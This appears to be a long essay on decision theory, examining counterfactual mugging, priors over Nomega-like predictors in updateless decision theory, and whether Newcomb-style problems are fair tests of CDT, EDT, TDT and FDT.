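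Another of Nesov's readers argued that "I see Omega" must be much likelier than "I see Omega, and Nomega is also watching". That is true, but Nomega can reward a policy of refusing even if it operates only in worlds that Omega never visits. Meeting Omega would settle the matter for an updateless agent only if Omega convinced her that she had given Nomega little weight from the start, and proving that Nomega isn't here would not be enough for that.

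Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that he can collect Nomega's $10,000 if it asks what he would do knowing about Nomega, but not if it asks what he would do without knowing. The distinction is sensible, because a policy can include one answer for people who have evidence of Nomega and another for people who don't. But it doesn't help in the case described above, where Nomega checks the answer you would have given without having met it.

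### Lizards and learning

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives the problem a more general form. Suppose an agent's prior gives her a 50 percent chance of living on Earth and a 50 percent chance of living in Lizard World. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy takes account of what she has learned, which includes refusing to pay Omega. If she is certain to meet Omega on Earth, paying is worth half of $4,950 to her and refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards give, so she should refuse if they give more than $4,950. UDT keeps the probability of Lizard World at 50 percent, so she should still refuse after forty years on Earth without seeing a lizard.

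Demski lists three conditions that must hold before we can say that UDT pays Omega. The agent must have learned a fair amount about the world, she must have strong evidence that she faces the problem described, and nothing else in her prior may push her towards a different answer. Demski thinks the last condition is a large assumption. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what her world is like, and a broad prior includes many peculiar worlds.

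In the discussion under Demski's essay, one reader objected that ordinary agents have the same trouble. Someone might never eat apples because she thinks a god who never otherwise intervenes will probably reward her for it after death. Demski accepted the comparison but thought UDT was worse off. That seems right about worlds the agent can test. An ordinary agent can stop caring what lizards reward once she has good evidence that she isn't in Lizard World, but an updateless agent can't.

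Demski also considers a compromise in which the agent, at each time *t*, judges her policies by the beliefs she held at some earlier time *f*(*t*). *f*(*t*) increases without limit, so she eventually takes account of every fact. The lizards then drop out of her calculations, but in the end the coin does too. If Omega asks for another $100 every week because of the same toss, she will at some point stop paying. Demski offers the rule mainly to show what UDT lacks, and doesn't insist that rational agents follow it.

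The compromise suggests when someone could be entitled to the middle row of the table. Suppose she learned years ago that Omega plays this game in her world and that Nomega doesn't exist, and she learned about today's toss only this morning. If she judges her policies by what she knew last year, the toss is still uncertain but Nomega is already ruled out, so she pays. In Nesov's story she can't do this, because she hears about Omega and the coin in the same conversation.

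### Is Nomega less likely?

The objector can't assume that *q* equals *p*, and one reason to put *q* lower is simplicity. Ray Solomonoff's prior, a popular choice for idealised learners, halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra binary digit its description needs. Nomega's description has to mention Omega's offer and your response to it, so it should be longer than Omega's. One extra digit would make *q*/*p* equal to 0.5, which is slightly too high for paying to be the better choice. Two would make it 0.25, and a hundred would make a Nomega with a $10,000 prize negligible.

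This is a good answer to Nomega as first described, but a weaker one to the lizards. A rule such as "reward agents who act on what they have learned" doesn't mention Omega, and nobody has shown that it takes more digits to write down. The objector can also add a few digits to the description that make the reward enormous, unless there is a limit on how much any reward is worth to the agent.

Motives are harder to compare. People often favour those who would have treated them well if their positions had been reversed. One of Nesov's readers imagined that a lottery company came to your house while you were out, with two $100 tickets left and a $10,000 prize still to be won. Your friend Bob bought one for you with his own money, and it lost. Most people would repay Bob, and it is much easier to see why somebody would reward people who repay such debts than people who don't. But repaying Bob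 also keeps the friendship and encourages him to do the same again, so even a follower of CDT may pay him. Paying Omega brings no such future benefits, and Omega's reasons for playing its game are as obscure as Nomega's.

A record of what predictors reward would be better evidence than guesses about their motives. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a forerunner of the case by Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god every day, and the god rewards him if he would have given to a beggar. Because the meetings are daily, the traveller can learn what gods reward and, if some prefer misers, roughly how many do. Nesov's player meets Omega only once and has no such information.

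Some readers hoped to avoid estimating anything by pairing each being that rewards refusal with an equally likely one that rewards paying. If every pair cancels, only Omega's offer matters, and you should pay. But the cancelling has to be almost exact. Suppose these other beings are together 1,000 times as likely as Omega and each gives $10,000. If 50.025 percent of their probability belongs to beings that reward refusal and 49.975 percent to beings that reward paying, refusing is the better policy. When a reader pointed out that the lizards might have opposites, Demski admitted to having overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. That position is reasonable, since nobody has shown that the opposites balance or which way they lean.

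### Writing the prior into the story

Defenders of the case can stipulate that there is no Nomega. A reply under *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* says that people normally discuss these cases with the agent's prior specified, and another explains that Nesov made Omega trustworthy to rule out other possibilities. On this view, a thought experiment tests one feature of a theory, and its author should change the story if another feature interferes.

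They can also argue that the objection proves too much. If a critic may invent a being that rewards the opposite policy, she can reverse the verdict in any case that depends on what an agent would do. Nobody can rule out such a being as unfair to a particular theory, because Nomega responds only to what you would do. So no such case could test UDT unless authors may exclude these beings.

That is a good reason to allow the stipulation, but it also implies that the case needs one. The author has to state it, because Omega's honesty doesn't guarantee it. Omega can be truthful about its own coin and rule even if you might easily have met Nomega instead.

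Appealing to commitment doesn't supply the missing prior either. One commenter on Nesov's post argues that any AI that would refuse Omega will rewrite itself so that it pays. But whether it would depends on which beings it expects to meet. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent who chooses a whole policy by UDT never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided that its payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour. The proof works for any prior, so neither an agent that pays because its prior favours Omega nor one that refuses because its prior favours Nomega would strictly prefer to rewrite itself.

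### Why Newcomb's problem is less exposed

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has a possible opposite, who fills the opaque box only for people it expects to take both boxes. Suppose you know only that you face one of these two predictors and that each is right 99 percent of the time. EDT then recommends taking one box only if the reverse predictor is less than about 0.998 times as likely as the usual one, so if they are equally likely, it recommends taking both.

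But players in Newcomb's problem normally know the predictor's record. In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega has been right on 100 observed occasions, and everyone who took only the opaque box found the million in it. Even one such observation is 99 times as likely with the usual predictor as with the reverse one, so it cuts *q*/*p* from 1 to about 0.01. EDT takes this evidence into account and still recommends one box, while CDT recommends both boxes whichever predictor filled them.

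An updateless agent is more exposed to this problem, even here. Suppose some Nomega gives $10,000 to anyone who would take both boxes if they met Omega. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing gains $999,000 over two-boxing in Omega's game, so this Nomega would have to be about 100 times as likely as Omega to make two-boxing the better policy. If it gave $1 million, it would only have to be about as likely as Omega. The 100 observations don't lower Nomega's weight in the agent's prior, just as forty years on Earth don't lower the weight of the lizards.

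The important difference from counterfactual mugging is that one-boxing doesn't require UDT. An agent can learn everything about the predictor except its prediction and still have EDT's reason for taking one box. In counterfactual mugging, the reason for paying disappears once she takes account of how the coin landed. Anyone who recommends paying has to evaluate the policy from a standpoint where she didn't know the result, and then say what else she didn't know.

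Demski makes a related point about how people translate the two stories into mathematics. For Newcomb's problem, they can use the description as the prior. In counterfactual mugging, the description says that the coin has landed tails, and they have to replace this with a fifty-fifty chance before UDT will recommend paying. They usually make that change without comment and still treat Omega's existence as certain.

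### What the prior has to cover

A complete version of the case must therefore say from which standpoint the agent evaluates her policies, and which facts she already knows there. It must also cover everyone else who would treat her differently depending on how she would answer Omega. Let *w* stand for each situation outside Omega's game in which her answer would make a difference. Paying is the better policy when

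4,950*p* > Σ P(*w*) × [value of refusing in *w* − value of paying in *w*].

Nomega contributes one term to this sum, 10,000*q*, and beings that reward paying contribute negative terms. The author doesn't need a probability for every possible world, because a world in which nobody cares how she would answer Omega adds the same amount to both policies. He doesn't need each term separately either. He can fill the gap with one sentence saying that their total is below 4,950*p*, just as one sentence can supply the missing shares of one-boxers and two-boxers.

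For counterfactual mugging, that sentence could be: "Judge your policy as if you knew that Omega would play this game with you, that its coin was fair, and that nobody else would ever reward or punish you for how you would answer it." UDT then recommends paying, while EDT and CDT still recommend refusing. Nesov's original wording was underspecified only for UDT, because EDT and CDT treat the coin's result as known. The repaired case shows that UDT pays when an agent's prior contains Omega and nobody who would reward refusing or punish paying. Someone with a broader prior who meets Omega tomorrow would still have to estimate *q*/*p*.

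## A prize for following a named theory

Nomega rewards people for what they would choose, but a being could also reward them for how they reason. Suppose it scans your brain and pays you $1,000,000 if you follow CDT and nothing if you follow any other theory. The story is consistent and leaves out nothing important. Followers of CDT end up richer than everyone else, but nobody thinks this is a reason to accept CDT, since another being could just as easily pay followers of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that any theory can be penalized in cases like this.

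The case therefore fails as a test of decision theories. It still matters because many two-boxers think Newcomb's problem works the same way, with the predictor paying a prize to people who choose irrationally.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis used the question as the title of a 1981 paper. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, reports that Lewis looked for a case that would let two-boxers ask it back and decided there was none. A two-boxer is certain that the choice she considers irrational goes with a rich reward. A follower of EDT can never be in that position, because if she were certain that a choice went with a rich reward, EDT would recommend it.

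Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already answered the taunt in 1978. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, they say that if a good predictor rewards people for predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". They supported this with a version where players open the opaque box first and then decide whether to take the $1,000 as well. Of a million players, 10,000 find a million dollars, and all but 100 of those leave the $1,000 behind, although EDT and CDT both recommend taking it. If winnings show who is rational, it is rational to leave $1,000 that nobody can now take from you. Gibbard and Harper thought this absurd, and concluded that the argument from winnings must be flawed.

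Gibbard and Harper's example is awkward for followers of EDT, who can't taunt two-boxers for ending up poorer and then take the visible $1,000 themselves. Yudkowsky avoids this inconsistency by accepting that the player should leave the $1,000, a conclusion Gibbard and Harper call absurd. He points out that anyone who could commit herself before the prediction would commit to leaving it. He also thinks we could never change theories if we rejected a new one whenever its choices looked foolish by the standards of the old one. That is a fair warning, but the choice may look foolish simply because the player wants money and gives some up for nothing.

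James Joyce answered the taunt with a dialogue between Rachel, who takes the extra money, and Irene, who refuses it. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the type who refuses, but says she envies Irene's options, not her choice. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* replies that a rational person never envies someone else's mere choice, because she could make that choice herself. But Rachel doesn't quite envy Irene's choice, because if she had stood in front of Irene's full box, she would have taken the extra money too and left with $1,001,000.

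### Paying for the choice or for the reasoning

Yudkowsky's main reply is that Newcomb's predictor doesn't reward any particular way of reasoning. He calls a problem decision-determined if its payoff rule uses no facts about the agent except what she chooses, or will choose, in decisions she faces during the problem. In an action-determined problem, the only facts about her that the rule can use are acts she has already performed. CDT does as well as any theory can in action-determined problems, but Newcomb's problem isn't one of them, because the predictor fills the box before the player acts.

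Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory, but they admit that they have no formal definition of fairness.

A record of payoffs is not enough to show that a problem is fair. Yudkowsky imagines that everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. People with a certain gene would be ill for only a day after taking B, but none of them has tried it. The outcome therefore seems from the record to depend only on the choice, although it also depends on the gene.

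This suggests a substitution test, in which we replace the agent with someone who would make the same choices in every situation that is part of the problem, but who reasons differently or has different genes. If the payoff changes, the problem rewards something other than the agent's choices.

A prize for following a named theory fails this test. Suppose a man has never heard of decision theory and takes whatever he is offered. He and a follower of CDT would both accept the million, but the being gives it only to her. Yudkowsky's "Alphabetical Box" also fails. In that problem, box A contains a million dollars only if the predictor expects you to choose by alphabetical order, so someone who picks A after calculating that it is the better box gets nothing. An artificial agent that could rewrite its own program would have a good reason to start choosing alphabetically, but Yudkowsky doesn't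 take that as a criticism of its earlier program.

A being might instead pay the same amount to everyone it expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares still exclude this case, because the being pays people for their behaviour in a different problem. Yudkowsky's own definition excludes more than he may want. In counterfactual mugging, what you get on heads depends on what you would have done on tails, a decision you never face. To count that problem as fair, the definition has to cover what an agent *would* choose.

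Newcomb's problem passes the substitution test if the predictor is equally good at predicting everyone. You can replace a one-boxer who follows EDT with one who follows FDT, or with someone who always picks the last option in alphabetical order ("one" comes after "both"). The predictor still foresees one-boxing and puts the million in the opaque box.

Wells describes a predictor who scans each player's brain for a property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. A one-boxer who lacks the property finds the box empty. This predictor rewards the property, just as one who relies on a questionnaire about decision theory rewards the theory. Yudkowsky notices a smaller problem of this kind in Nozick's rule about players who toss a coin. A player who takes one box because of a coin toss gets nothing, while a player who reasons her way to the same choice gets a million. Yudkowsky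 repairs the case by assuming either that the player has no coin or that the predictor can foresee how it will land.

Newcomb's problem differs from a prize for following a named theory when the predictor can follow any kind of reasoning to its conclusion. A two-boxer can't complain that she is poor because she follows CDT, since anyone else who predictably takes both boxes is just as poor.

The predictor also doesn't need to like irrational people. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert who can't lie convincingly. In Yudkowsky's version, rescuing the hitchhiker costs a selfish driver $20 in food and petrol, and the driver stops only if he expects a $100 reward once they reach town. He leaves behind people who would refuse to pay because he would lose $20 by rescuing them, not because he dislikes them.

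### A box filled for somebody else

A forum post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, describes a harder case for timeless decision theory (TDT). Omega truthfully says that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if the agent took both. The other box contains $1,000 as usual.

An agent who follows TDT reasons that her choice and the simulated agent's choice must match, since the same procedure produces both. She takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A follower of CDT can work out that the simulated agent also took one box, so he knows that the million is there. He takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A follower of EDT can do the same. If the visible box contained $900,000, the followers of CDT and EDT would each get $1,900,000, while the follower of TDT would still get $1,000,000.

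Omega's announcement needs careful wording, because the simulated agent has to hear it too. If Omega truthfully tells the simulated agent about an earlier simulation, there must have been another before that, and so on without end. Omega can avoid this regress by saying that it fills the box according to what a TDT agent does on hearing this very announcement, without saying whether the listener is that agent.

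The case seems to pass the substitution test. The million is in the box whoever is choosing, so anyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. But no follower of TDT ever takes both, just as nobody with the unusual gene ever took vaccine B. According to TDT, if a follower did take both, the simulated agent would have done so too, and the follower would get only $1,000. According to CDT, the million would still be there and she would get $1,001,000. So we can't say whether the problem is fair until we settle how to evaluate such conditionals, which is what the two theories disagree about.

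One reader of the post argued that TDT faces a different problem from the other theories. A CDT agent knows that he isn't the agent Omega simulated, but a TDT agent doesn't know whether she is. She lacks this information because of the procedure she follows, not because of anything she chose. That is a good reason to call the problem unfair, and Yudkowsky's definition doesn't capture it.

Another reader imagined TDT-prime, a program that differs from TDT only trivially, such as by a comment in its code. If TDT-prime knows that Omega simulated TDT, it can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. But Omega could simulate TDT-prime instead, and then TDT-prime would lose the extra $1,000. Programs that treated every such difference as important might also stop cooperating with near-copies of themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

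Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case in a footnote, a game that punishes anyone who acts in the same way as a copy of Fiona, their agent who follows FDT. Fiona always loses. They suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, who follows CDT, in a game that punishes anyone who acts like Carl. They admit that they don't know how to find the matching game in general. In Omega's case it is easy, because we only have to change whom Omega simulates:

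| Whom Omega simulates | A follower of TDT gets | A follower of CDT gets |
|---|---|---|
| A follower of TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A follower of CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The person choosing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One of the two theories' followers, by a coin toss | $500,000 on average | $501,000 on average |

These figures assume that the follower of CDT is sure that he isn't the simulated agent. If Omega simulates a follower of the same theory as the person choosing, a follower of TDT gets a thousand times as much as a follower of CDT. When Omega simulates the person choosing, the problem is Newcomb's problem.

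Another commenter on the post mentions the coin-toss version, which is more troubling because Omega treats the two theories exactly alike and the follower of CDT still comes out $1,000 ahead. The box is full half the time, and only because a follower of TDT would leave the $1,000. If she took both boxes as he does, each of them would get $1,000. So although he ends up richer, by TDT's reckoning she would lose $499,000 by imitating him.

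### Can any theory avoid such a problem?

The same post describes a game that can be designed to defeat any theory. Omega shows you ten boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000, and you may take only one. It has simulated followers of some theory X many times and put the money in the box they were least likely to take. If several boxes tied, it used the one with the lowest number.

Whatever X recommends, the ten probabilities add up to 100 percent, so the smallest can't be more than 10 percent. A follower of X therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of finding the money. If X recommends picking at random, every box ties and the money is in box 1. Anyone who doesn't follow X and can work this out takes box 1 and is certain to win. With a thousand boxes, a follower of X would have at most a 0.1 percent chance.

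This argument resembles the diagonal argument about counterpredictive agents, but here Omega's rule does the opposite of what someone does. The game pays the same prize to anyone who picks the right box, so it seems to pass the substitution test. If it counts as fair, no theory can do at least as well as every rival in all fair problems. To keep that goal, a supporter of FDT has to count problems as unfair if their rules single out a procedure, even when the person choosing doesn't follow it. Newcomb's problem meets this stricter requirement because its rule refers only to the player's own choice.

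### The same payoffs or the same opportunities

Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair for a reason that the substitution test does not address. He begins by improving the one-boxer's argument. Expected returns are just the values that EDT assigns, so appealing to them can't persuade anyone who rejects EDT. One-boxers do better to start from the observed difference in wealth and argue that its best explanation is that one-boxers choose well.

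To show how this explanation can fail, Wells describes a game called Bluecomb. An observer looks at your eyes and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they look blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets a million. Green, who doesn't, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer, but he could have had another $1,000 each time, while Green could not have done better. Wells thinks the two players in Newcomb's problem are in the same position, because the one-boxer faces a full box and the two-boxer an empty one.

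The substitution test separates Bluecomb from Newcomb's problem, because changing a player's eye colour while keeping her choice the same changes her payoff in Bluecomb, but not in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who follows everyone's reasoning equally well. Wells can answer that a two-boxer can't fill her box by the time she chooses, just as Green can't change his eye colour. One-boxers care that people who choose alike get the same payoffs in Newcomb's problem, while two-boxers care that people who choose differently don't have the same opportunities. Calling the problem fair or unfair therefore mostly repeats the disagreement about what to choose.

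Wells then offers what Lewis could not find, a case in which followers of EDT are predictably poorer than followers of CDT and have had the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has foreseen which you will do and has set a light accordingly:

| In the box | Predictor expects you to take it for free | Predictor expects you to pay for it |
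|---|---|---|
| $6,000 cheque | Light on | A coin toss sets the light |
| $4,000 bill | A coin toss sets the light | Light off |

You may look at the light before you decide, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and you pay for the box, it must contain the cheque, so you gain $3,000. If you take it for free, the chance of the cheque is two in three, for an average gain of about $2,667, so EDT recommends paying. If the light is off and you take the box for free, it must contain the bill, and you lose $4,000. If you pay, the chance of the cheque is one in three, for an average loss of about $3,667, so EDT again recommends paying.

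A follower of EDT can foresee that if she looks at the light, she will pay $3,000 for the box whatever she sees and lose $2,000 on average. If she instead pays the $2,000 fee, she will take the box for free and lose $1,000 on average, so she pays the fee. A follower of CDT looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

Wells considers the reply that the follower of EDT is poorer only because she can't commit in advance to taking the box for free. He answers that the follower of CDT can't commit either, so this doesn't explain the difference between them. Someone who accepts the tickle defence could reply that a sufficiently self-aware player already knows what the predictor expected, so paying would give her no further evidence about the box. If that reply fails, the loss is evidence against EDT, but it doesn't support CDT over every rival. Updateless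 decision theory recommends the same choices as CDT here, because a policy of taking the box for free whatever the light shows gains $1,000 on average.

Equal opportunity is not enough to make the difference in wealth count against EDT. In the ten-box game, everyone has the same opportunity because the money is in the same box whoever plays, but a follower of the simulated theory still loses because Omega placed the money to keep it from people who follow that theory. Wells's case is better evidence because a coin flip determines whether the box is filled and the rules don't refer to any theory.

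### Two foolish professors

Part of the appeal of "Why ain'cha rich?" is that the losers look ridiculous. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, tests this reaction on both theories. Professor Causey, who follows CDT, puts his finger in every electrical socket he passes. Each socket has already scanned his brain to predict whether he will touch it. If it predicted that he would, it shocks him when he touches it and would give him a slightly stronger shock from a distance if he didn't. If it predicted that he wouldn't, it is harmless and plays a pleasant tune when touched. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey does it and gets a shock every time. First-year students who leave the sockets alone are never hurt.

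Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT, is about to fire a stun gun at a visitor, Neutra, for Neutra's own good. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would fire, and gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Neutra will almost certainly have had one shock in total if Evidentia fires now, and twenty if she doesn't. Neutra remembers whether she was shocked last week and begs Evidentia not to fire. When Neutra tries to explain, Evidentia covers her ears, because she knows that either answer would persuade her to put the gun down.

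Most people at first think both professors are irrational, but the two choices have the same structure. Leaving the socket alone and firing the stun gun both correspond to taking one box. If the scanner and the device model the professors' reasoning, FDT recommends both choices, as EDT does. Elga concludes that anyone who defends a theory's answer to Newcomb's problem must also explain why the opposite answer is tempting.

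One explanation, which he suggests himself and credits partly to the philosopher Adam Bales, is that we may not fully believe what the professors tell us about their equipment. If the socket might be an ordinary one, or the device might be a smoke detector, even the agents' own theories may advise against what they do. Suppose an ordinary shock is ten times as bad as the tune is pleasant, and the stronger shock is worse than the ordinary one by as much as the tune is pleasant. Then CDT recommends leaving the socket alone once the chance that it is ordinary exceeds one in eleven. Evidentia would need much stronger doubts before EDT advised her not to fire. She expects firing to save Neutra nineteen shocks, so EDT recommends it unless she is about 95 percent sure that the device is a smoke detector. This explanation therefore works better for the sockets than for the stun gun, unless readers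 find the story about the device almost unbelievable.

### Whose winnings to compare

Schwarz objects that it isn't even clear which theory's followers do best, because that depends on how we measure success. Suppose both boxes are transparent, the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and 2,000 people play. Half of them take one box whatever they see, and the other half always take both.

| | Players who see a full box | Players who see an empty box | Average for the group |
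|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Always take both | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Among players who see the same thing, those who take both boxes are always $1,000 richer, but among all players, those who take one box are $979,000 richer on average. Schwarz prefers the first comparison because he thinks we should judge a theory by how well it handles a range of decision problems, however they arose. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the second because an agent's way of choosing affects which problems she faces. Schwarz concedes he can't prove his measure is better. The two comparisons closely match the dominance argument and the expected-utility argument, so counting the money doesn't give either side a new reason.

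Schwarz accepts that the second comparison suits an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build. But the engineer's answer depends on where the agent will live. If someone there gives followers of FDT only bad options, the engineer should build something else. Supporters of FDT will call that environment unfair, and Schwarz replies that they have no neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always does best. A two-boxer can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's own definition, because the outcome depends on the contents of the box as well as on her behaviour. The substitution test gives a partly neutral answer. It excludes the named prize and Bluecomb without assuming any of the three theories, but it can't settle the case of the simulated TDT agent.

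Schwarz's counterexample to FDT resembles that case. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, while a follower of CDT with the same kind of father would stay childless and be happier. The father corresponds to the simulated agent, and the son is worse off because they share a procedure. A supporter of FDT can reply that this comparison leaves out the men who were never born because their fathers chose not to have children, which raises the same dispute about whom to compare.

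An agent's goals can also affect how rich it becomes. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT but cares about other people and has enough pride to resist blackmail even when resisting harms it. It would do well in many of the cases that supporters of FDT cite, because of its goals rather than its decision theory. Comparing winnings therefore tests the theories only if the agents have the same goals.

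Even if the agents have the same goals and the predictor responds only to choices, the one-boxers' wealth in Newcomb's problem supports only Burgess's advice to commit to taking one box before the scan. Two-boxers already accept that advice. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a follower of CDT would pay up to $979,000 before the scan to be bound to taking one box.
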